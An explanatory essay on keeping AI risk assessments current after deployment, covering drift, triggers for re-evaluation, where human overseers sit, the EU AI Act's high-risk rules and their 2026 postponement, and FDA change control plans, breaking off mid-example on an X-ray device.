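# Keeping AI risk management current after deployment, and deciding when human oversight is required

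## Why a risk assessment goes out of date after deployment

AI risk management means finding the ways an AI system could cause harm, judging how likely and serious each one is, and reducing those that matter. Hospitals do it before using software to read scans, banks before using a model to screen loan applications, and AI developers before releasing a new chatbot. The provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, often shares this task with the deployer, which uses the system in its own work.

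Organisations do much of their risk assessment before an AI system is deployed and people start to rely on it. After that, the provider updates the software, the deployer finds new uses for it, and the people and events it deals with change. An assessment that was sound on release day may be wrong a year later without anybody noticing. Organisations therefore need a rule for when to reassess the risks, and they need to decide which risks require a person with the power to intervene.

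### The risk management cycle

An organisation's risk management framework is its standing procedure for this work, and it usually runs as a cycle. A team identifies the ways the system could do harm and estimates each one. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has public bodies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A likelihood of 3 means a chance between 20% and 50%, and a 4 means one between 50% and 80%. The team then compares the result with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk its leaders have agreed to bear, and chooses a response. It can drop the use, add mitigations (measures that make the harm less likely or less severe), pass part of the risk to a supplier, or accept the risk. Mitigations rarely remove a risk completely, so somebody with the authority to do so has to accept what remains, called the residual risk. From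 then on, the team monitors the system to see whether its estimates hold.

Two voluntary frameworks extend this cycle past release. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to monitor how a system behaves in production, track unanticipated risks, and plan periodic reviews at a frequency they set themselves. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it, and in July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), is an international standard for how an organisation manages all its AI systems. Its first edition is still current, and the European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged in March 2026. Cyberday, a software vendor, paraphrases the relevant clause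 in *Evaluation of AI-related risks* as requiring organisations to reassess at regular intervals and whenever someone proposes or makes a significant change to a system or its context.

Acceptance of the residual risk is the step most prone to going out of date. A manager who accepts a risk relies on an estimate based on tests of one version of the system, with certain data and users in mind. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the American framework, gives several reasons why such an estimate can fail. Laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Some risks are latent at first and grow as the system adapts. A deployer may not realise that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. Risk tolerance also shifts as policies and norms change, so a residual risk can become unacceptable even if the original estimate remains correct.

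### How an unchanged model becomes less reliable

A risk assessment can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 90% of cases where a disease is present (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of cases where the disease is absent (its specificity). A hospital tests it in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, then extends it to routine screening, where only 2% do.

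| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 27% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 94.5% | 94.9% |

If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). As *p* falls, there are fewer correct alarms, but the number of false ones barely changes, because nearly all patients are healthy and the detector flags 5% of healthy patients. Staff saw two correct alarms for every false one in the clinic, but in screening they see almost three false alarms for every correct one and may well start to ignore the alarms.

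Overall accuracy, the figure a manager is most likely to watch, has gone up slightly. But the chance that a given alarm is false has risen from 33% to 73%, which raises its likelihood score on the British scale from 3 to 4. If the hospital rates the impact of a false alarm at 4, the risk score rises from 12 to 16, even though the model has not changed.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, that can make the system's outputs less accurate. The difference between the two kinds matters for detecting drift. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. If the lender opens a branch near a university and its applicants become much younger, the inputs have drifted. The predictions may still be good, since a twenty-year-old with a given income may repay just as often as the model predicts. If instead interest rates double,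 and the same sort of people apply with the same incomes but default more often, the relation between inputs and outcomes has drifted even though the inputs look unchanged.

The lender can spot the younger applicants within days by comparing this month's applications with the training data. The extra defaults take months or years to appear, and the lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A lender that monitored only inputs would therefore flag the younger applicants, who may be no problem, and miss the effect of the interest rates. The detector's case resembles both. The mix of patients changed, and so did the chance that an alarm is correct, even though a patient with the disease sets off the detector as often as before.

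### Five kinds of trigger

Re-evaluation means repeating all or part of a risk assessment on a system already in use, and revising the mitigations if needed. A trigger is anything that makes re-evaluation due: a date, a change to the system, a measurement of its performance, an incident, new knowledge, or a new context of use.

The simplest approach is to review the assessment on a fixed schedule. A yearly review requires no judgement about whether anything important has happened, and it catches slow changes that nobody thought to report. But a detector moved to a new clinic in February can run on the old assessment until December. Where a provider replaces the underlying model every few months, the version assessed in one yearly review may no longer be in use by the next. More frequent reviews take more staff time, and reviewers probably become less thorough after many reviews that find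 nothing.

Reassessing whenever somebody changes the system, for instance by installing a new model version or connecting a new data source, gives each review a known cause. It would never have led to a review of the detector, which did not change. The deployer also has to know about the change, and a supplier may update a model without telling its customers. Small updates can each fall below the threshold for review while a dozen of them add up to a different system.

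A performance threshold can catch drift whatever its cause. If the error rate or the number of complaints passes a set level, the team reassesses the risk. But a threshold covers only what somebody chose to measure, and only after the outcomes are known. A threshold on overall accuracy would not have shown that the detector's alarms had become unreliable. Averages can also hide severe failures for a small group of people, and NIST warns that organisations can oversimplify their measures or game them.

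Incidents are harder to dispute, because they show that a risk is real. But the harm has already happened by then, so incidents alone are a poor trigger for reassessing catastrophic risks. Somebody also has to recognise that the AI system was at fault, and a loan applicant who never learns that a model misjudged her will not file a report. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people to discuss incidents involving "SI", short for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. NIST's notice of the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), mentions gaps in preparedness and response, and lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the work still to do.

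A risk assessment can also go out of date because of new knowledge or new contexts of use, even if the software and its test scores stay the same. Researchers may publish a way of tricking models of a certain type, or office staff may begin to rank job applicants with a tool their employer bought to summarise documents. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* tells teams to expect unforeseen risks from shifts in usage and from outside events, because AI systems evolve and there is "no 'final version' to validate against". These changes can go unnoticed, so somebody has to look for them and judge whether a finding about a similar system applies to their own. The knowledge is also split between the provider, which hears about technical flaws, and the deployer, which sees what its staff do. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how customers may use a system.

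For the detector, a rule on new contexts would have caught the problem soonest, provided that someone in the hospital recognized screening as a new context. A threshold on the share of correct alarms would have caught it some weeks later, and a scheduled review would have caught it eventually.

### Where the human stands

Re-evaluation covers the whole system. A human overseer can also act on a single case, depending on where the organisation places them in the process.

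With a human in the loop, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it, as when a doctor signs a report before it enters a patient's file. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. Under later review, a person examines a sample of past outputs, or totals such as the refusal rate for each age group. Of the three, human-on-the-loop oversight is the easiest to claim without having it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of new guidance for American bank examiners, includes the condition that the person watching needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

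Reviewers see different errors depending on what they check. A doctor who reviews every alarm from the detector can catch false ones, but she never sees the missed cases, because those raise no alarm, and she may not notice that the disease has become five times rarer among her patients. A colleague who rechecks a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm can find some of the misses, and anyone who follows the monthly totals will see the drop in correct alarms. Neither can help the patient whose result was wrong last month, unless the hospital calls that patient back in time.

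*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) groups these activities under human oversight, which it defines as deliberate action by people to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to a sufficiently low level. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned people to the role and trained them for it. They monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an approval step that stops no errors is ineffective.

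The same researchers divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight concerns single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight concerns patterns across many cases, as when a system designer watches for drift and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. One person can hold roles in more than one layer, and information is supposed to pass between layers. In their example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist overrides a wrong output, a clinical safety officer reviews the emerging pattern, and a governance committee can then limit the tool to certain groups of patients. Overrides can therefore give a hospital a reason to reopen its risk assessment,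 for example if radiologists correct the tool twice as often as they did last spring.

Human oversight can fail at several points. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers must receive the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need permission, skill and willingness to act, as well as an intervention that is feasible at that moment. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers risked leaving the job to each other. Long periods of passive monitoring reduce attention, and productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. Overseers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite signs that it is wrong, which experimenters have measured in several settings. An organisation that overlooks these problems may make someone responsible for harm they have no real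 means of preventing.

### Which risks might call for a human

Few organisations can have a person check every output, so they need grounds for choosing which ones to check, and the obvious one is severity. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) build a risk grid from two judgements: how much the AI output influences a decision, and how bad a wrong decision would be. The second judgement combines the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before harm occurs. For the highest risks, they call for a "human in command", who keeps authority over the decision while the AI system only advises. They assign a human in the loop to medium risks and a human on the loop to lower ones. On this grid, loan approval is high risk, and scheduling hospital appointments is low to medium risk.

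The scheme is hard to apply when harm happens quickly. Kandikatla and Radeljić would require human confirmation, or strict human authority, for safety-critical manoeuvres by autonomous vehicles, such as collision avoidance. They acknowledge that human review causes delay in emergencies. The severity of a crash is a reason to involve a human, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so a person who needs even one second to confirm the manoeuvre may do so after the crash. For harms this fast, people probably have to do their work beforehand, through testing and built-in limits, or afterwards at the systemic layer.

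Irreversibility matters more for deciding when the human should act. Later review may be enough if a clerk can easily undo an error, but only approval beforehand can prevent harm from an action that is final. According to Morrison Foerster, the bank examiners' guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US regulator, suggests adjusting human involvement to the consequences of a use, the system's autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the volume it handles. This approach gives little weight to technical sophistication. OCC staff (2026) point out that a simple rule-based program with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

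An effect on rights is a different kind of reason to require human oversight. A wrongly refused benefit may cost the claimant little money if an appeal restores it quickly. Many people would still say she is owed a decision by someone who can listen to her and answer for the result, even if that official makes no fewer mistakes than the software. Under EU law, human oversight must protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

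The most awkward of the five properties is how easily a person can see the error. Kandikatla and Radeljić treat an error that is hard to detect as a greater risk, which on their scheme means more human involvement. Yet a reviewer who cannot recognise the error adds little by approving the output. A bank employee can check whether a model misread an applicant's salary, since the payslip is in the file. She has no comparable way to check a forecast that the applicant will default in three years. The case for having her review the forecast is weaker, even though the danger of an unnoticed mistake is greater. How much weight each property should get when they conflict is an open question.

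## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, includes duties both to reassess a system in use and to assign people to oversee it. The Act places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, and Annex III lists such purposes in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an independent check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do.

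Companies do not yet have to meet these requirements. The first were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products. For now, the only way to judge the rules is by their wording and by worked examples.

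### From monitoring data back to the risk assessment

Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires risk management to be "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider must first identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also evaluate any further risks that appear in data from the system's actual use. Finally, it must adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

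The provider takes those measures in order, first removing or reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible, then adding controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and finally giving deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must then be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 sets no numerical limit, so in practice the provider decides first and a regulator may disagree later. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital buys a well-designed system but has too few staff to check its outputs, the resulting risk lies largely outside the provider's duty.

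The data for the third step come from post-market monitoring, in which a provider systematically collects and analyses data on how its system performs in use. Article 72 requires the provider to plan this monitoring and continue it throughout the system's lifetime to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. For example, if the hospital that moved its disease detector from a clinic to routine screening sends its results to the provider, the provider can see that only 27% of alarms are now correct. False alarms in screening are then a known risk, and the provider has to deal with them in the next round of the cycle, perhaps by changing the alarm threshold or telling hospitals not to use the detector for screening.

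The loop depends on the hospital sending those results. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 makes it a deployer's duty to inform the provider "where relevant". Providers must review their risk management regularly, but they choose the interval. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but the Act does not require them to keep using those thresholds as alarm levels after release. A provider could comply by reviewing average accuracy once a year, and the detector's average accuracy went up.

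If a provider has reason to believe that its system no longer conforms to the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately bring the system back into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

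Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It normally has at most 15 days to do this, counted from the day it learns of the incident or, in some cases, the day the deployer does. The limit is 10 days if someone has died. It is two days for widespread infringements and for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A provider that lacks some of the facts may file an incomplete report and finish it later.

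After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take its own measures. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. The Commission published that draft on 26 September 2025, almost eight weeks after the Act's deadline for the guidance.

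For AI medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since medical device law has its own reporting rules. The detector's problem might not lead to a report under either regime, because false alarms cause worry and unnecessary follow-up tests but perhaps no single event that would be considered a serious incident.

### When a change requires a new assessment

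Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change can invalidate that assessment, and the Act calls such a change a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines which changes qualify. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include companies and regulators. Several of those members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents, but all three companies have an interest in how often an update requires a new assessment.

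Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight, or modify the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

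The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment even if the current deployer keeps using it. However, Schnurr points to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. For example, a hiring tool could adjust to recruiters' feedback within limits the provider had already assessed, but changes beyond those limits would not be exempt. American change control plans for medical devices rest on a similar idea.

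Both the definition and the exemption use the initial assessment as their reference point, and Schnurr observes that this gives providers a strategic choice. A provider that describes its system's purpose and expected changes broadly has more to assess at the start and less to reassess later. It therefore matters whether anyone checks that evidence supports the broad description. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems. Of the systems covered by Annex III, only biometric ones currently go to independent assessment bodies.

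Whether a new use of the detector modifies its intended purpose can depend on how the provider worded that purpose. If the provider had it assessed for "helping doctors diagnose patients referred with symptoms", a hospital that uses it to screen people without symptoms has arguably modified the purpose. If the purpose is instead documented as "detecting the disease in adults", screening falls within it and triggers no new obligations, even though a far larger share of the alarms are now false. A lawyer could also argue that using the same software on a new group of patients is not "a change to an AI system" at all.

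Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The same happens to a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, or puts its own name on a high-risk system. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendment, this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

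Schnurr, however, finds no direct duty on the party that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and doubts that a provider with many customers could monitor what all of them do. The original provider may therefore keep collecting performance data from a customer whose system is no longer the one it assessed.

### A hiring tool and its updates

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a tool to screen job applications. The vendor had it assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined competency profile. Later, the retailer's HR department also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department gives the tool performance reviews and attendance records, which the original model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whom to hire.

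Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification unless the vendor's assessment anticipated all of them. Annex III lists promotion and recruitment as separate high-risk uses, so the tool's purpose has changed. The new data and the video feature may also alter its accuracy and risks. Since the retailer made the changes, it would become the provider and have to carry out the new conformity assessment, which an HR department is unlikely to have the staff to do.

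Four variants are harder to settle. In one, the retailer adds no data or features but uses the tool for every job it advertises, from warehouse worker to finance director. The tool is still used for recruitment, so its purpose has expanded within a single high-risk use. Schnurr thinks one can assume that a move from one listed use to another is substantial, but finds the law ambiguous about expansion within one. The danger seems real, because a model trained to identify good shop assistants may be poor at identifying good accountants.

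In another variant, HR regularly retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind, and this routine maintenance can counter drift, but it may also improve performance for some demographic groups and worsen it for others. Suppose each monthly retraining lowers accuracy for applicants over fifty by half a percentage point. After a year, the loss is six points. A team that compares each version only with the previous one will never see a drop larger than half a point, so it also needs to compare each new version with the one the provider assessed.

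HR may also use the vendor's settings to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes who is shortlisted without changing the code or training data. For instance, if HR doubles the weight on unbroken employment, fewer parents who took time off will reach an interview. The vendor's decision to offer these settings suggests that it foresaw their use, but it may not have assessed every combination. A provider could reasonably limit the settings to a range it has tested.

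In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the tool's predictions. Whether this requires a new assessment depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such a replacement or the exemption for continued learning covers it. The exemption seems a poor fit because the vendor replaced the model instead of letting it continue learning. Higher average accuracy would not settle the question either, since accuracy can still fall for some group of applicants. The vendor remains the provider, so it is responsible for any new assessment, but the retailer's staff may be relying on what they learned about the old model's mistakes.

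These cases all start from an assessed system. Many companies instead license a general-purpose assistant that has never had a conformity assessment for a high-risk use. Its underlying model may fall under separate rules, which an EU code of practice explains in detail. If a company builds a tool on the assistant to filter applicants by their CVs, Schnurr considers the company the provider of a new high-risk system. The company's status is less clear if HR employees rank candidates themselves but ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some then start asking it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Nobody has decided to deploy a hiring tool, and there is no earlier assessment to compare the change with. A low threshold for treating this use as a new high-risk system would turn a great many employers into providers, while a high one would leave a system that influences hiring outside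 the rules.

### A permitted update in a hospital

The test for substantial modification applies to one system at a time, and Schnurr's hospital example shows what this can miss. The hospital uses four systems from different vendors. Before surgery, one estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications. A second uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic. A third monitors patients on the ward and warns of deterioration. Its alarm thresholds are tighter for patients rated high-risk and looser for the rest, to reduce needless alarms for nurses. A fourth uses the ward system's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

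The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors validated their systems with the old scores. Suppose the old version overstated the risk for many patients over eighty and rated them high-risk. The new version correctly rates some of them lower. The ward system then gives those patients looser thresholds and warns about them later, and the discharge system also receives its information later. The ward system may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

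The Act partly addresses this problem. Article 72 requires providers to analyse, as part of their monitoring and where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems, and Recital 155 extends this to other devices and software. Suppliers of components built into a high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and help that its provider needs. But the hospital's four systems are separate products, and according to Schnurr, the Act largely does not specify how companies should notify one another of changes. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so it would be sensible for it to ask each vendor to announce recalibrations and to test the ward system on old cases with the new scores before accepting the update.

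### Schnurr's proposed tests

To make the boundary more predictable, Schnurr proposes that the Commission's AI Office publish criteria for changes that affect compliance. A change would be likely to qualify if it adds functions that create new or greater risks, or if it significantly affects the system's performance at its task or properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. The guidance would include numerical thresholds where feasible. Lists of changes that do and do not count would also help, and EU guidance on medical device software already contains such lists.

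Schnurr also proposes that the guidance cover changes outside the model. Connecting a system to new tools or changing its output filter or human oversight can alter its risks. Changes in oversight are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. For example, a provider's assessment may assume that a person will check each shortlist. If the employer later has that person check only one in twenty, that mitigation is largely lost.

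Schnurr prefers light treatment of routine updates, arguing that companies might stop improving their systems if every improvement could lead to another assessment. The concern is fair, since an outdated model can be more dangerous than an updated one, though the technology companies among CERRE's members would probably favour this position too. The paper's most useful suggestion is a stricter one, a possible periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. This would catch the hiring tool that loses half a point a month, but it would also mean more compliance work. A provider and a regulator may still disagree about what "significantly" means in the criteria.

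### What the Act requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Deployers must supply the people who do this. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The arrangement could be a human in the loop, a human on the loop or something else.

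As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

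Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, has a stricter rule. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks can reduce the number of false matches that are confirmed. If each reviewer confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one in 25. If the second reviewer follows the first, or both misjudge the same blurred images, the share they both confirm may stay close to one in five.

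The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A mistaken match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or refusal at the border. Judged by severity and reversibility, the case for a second reviewer is at least as strong there as in a shop or a stadium.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months. A lender whose loan defaults mostly occur after two years would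 need to keep its logs for much longer to find out whether its overseers had approved bad forecasts.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do to them. They must also describe their arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

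A deployer must update this assessment if it considers that any of these elements has changed or is out of date. This covers some changes that might not count as substantial modifications, such as a new group of applicants or a doubling of an overseer's caseload. But the duty begins only when the deployer notices the change, and there is no deadline for checking. The retailer with the hiring tool would normally have no such assessment to update, because Article 27 does not cover private employers that provide no public service.

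### Does the Act guarantee effective oversight?

Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum rate at which human reviewers must catch errors, and neither expressly requires anyone to measure that rate. Suppose two banks use similar software to assess loan applications, and each assigns a trained officer with the authority to override it. Each officer reviews 1,000 refusals, 50 of which are wrong. One officer reverses 40 of the wrong refusals, and the other reverses only three. Both banks may have met their duties under Article 26, and both software providers may have supplied a clear interface and a warning about automation bias.

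The Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but someone who is aware of the bias may still accept a wrong recommendation at the end of a long shift. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk directly. They propose that technical standards refer to the state of research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

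Article 14, however, refers to systems that people can oversee "effectively", and defines the aim of oversight as preventing or reducing risk. If a provider counts human review among the measures that make its residual risk acceptable, it should have evidence that the review works. Article 72 then requires the provider to monitor continued compliance with the high-risk requirements, which include Article 14. On this reading, a provider that learned of the bank where the officer caught three errors in 50 could not simply treat its oversight measures as adequate.

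This reading is plausible, but it makes the provider responsible, and the provider cannot control how many cases a bank gives its officer or whether her manager discourages overrides. The bank controls both, but its own duty concerns the people it assigns and does not extend to how many errors they catch. The Act therefore secures several conditions for effective oversight without guaranteeing that oversight is effective. A legally required detection rate would also have problems, since a bank often cannot know which refusals were wrong, and a rate that suits the reading of scans might make no sense for loans. Regulators could more easily ask deployers to plant known errors among the cases and record how many the overseers find.

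### The postponement and the missing guidance

The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents from the European standards bodies, to turn its general requirements into specific ones. A provider that follows them can presume it complies with the Act. When Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026, they gave the late arrival of these standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. National authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late too. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs without justification.

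The Commission had proposed delaying the rules until it confirmed that standards and other support were available, by at most 16 months for Annex III purposes and 12 months for products. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates at those limits. Companies now know when they must comply, but the rules will apply then even if the standards are not ready.

The guidelines on substantial modification are also missing, and Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the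 Commission released them on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. A company deciding whether replacing a model requires a new assessment can rely only on the definition, the recital and arguments such as Schnurr's.

Guidance on monitoring will also come late. The original Act empowered the Commission to impose a harmonised template for providers' monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisations. These are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. A voluntary template may make it harder for authorities to compare data from different providers.

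The case for the delay is strongest for small providers, which would otherwise have to guess what the standards will require and might have to pay for an assessment twice. But the delay also leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the protections for another 16 months, largely because public institutions and standards bodies missed their own deadlines. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an analysis by the law firm William Fry, notes that the detailed guidance that industry had asked for arrived in the same week that the rules it explains were postponed.

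The amended timetable postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, which still applies from 2 August 2026. But these two articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply, so the articles seem to have little practical effect until December 2027.

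The postponement will have a more lasting effect because Article 111(2) exempts older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the July regulation, one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A private employer could therefore still buy new copies of an exempt hiring tool in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

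Moving the starting date also moved the cut-off for this exemption. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but now it can stay exempt as long as its design does not change significantly. As Article 111(2) is worded, drift or a rising error rate does not end the exemption. Providers therefore have a reason to release a product before the deadline and then avoid major improvements, even if monitoring shows that the product needs them.

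## Medical AI under the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, including software that reads scans or estimates a patient's risk. It authorises a device based on evidence about one version. This works for a scalpel, which stays the same for years, but the maker of a diagnostic model usually wants to retrain it as new images come in, and patients may be worse off if the maker doesn't.

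Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker normally has to file again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a company that retrains its model every quarter could have to file four times a year.

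### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The maker describes its planned changes in the original application. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a separate authorisation for each, according to *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025 to replace the December 2024 version. The guidance applies to all three routes to market.

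FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **Planned modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners.
- **Modification protocol.** The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores a new version must reach.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

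A change outside the plan may still need a new submission. FDA provides a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers decide whether one is needed (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA may ask for revisions to the plan before it authorises the device, according to RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists. By contrast, many providers will assess their own plans under the EU AI Act's exemption for planned changes.

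### Two updates to an X-ray device

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that a radiologist reads those first. The FDA has cleared it for use on adults' X-rays from two brands of scanner. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model for other scanner brands, but not to change the target condition or patient group.

Under the protocol, the company must keep its test images away from the engineers who train the model. It must show with 95% confidence that a new version detects more than 90% of collapsed lungs. The new version also must not score more than two percentage points below the version FDA cleared for either sex, any age group or any scanner brand.

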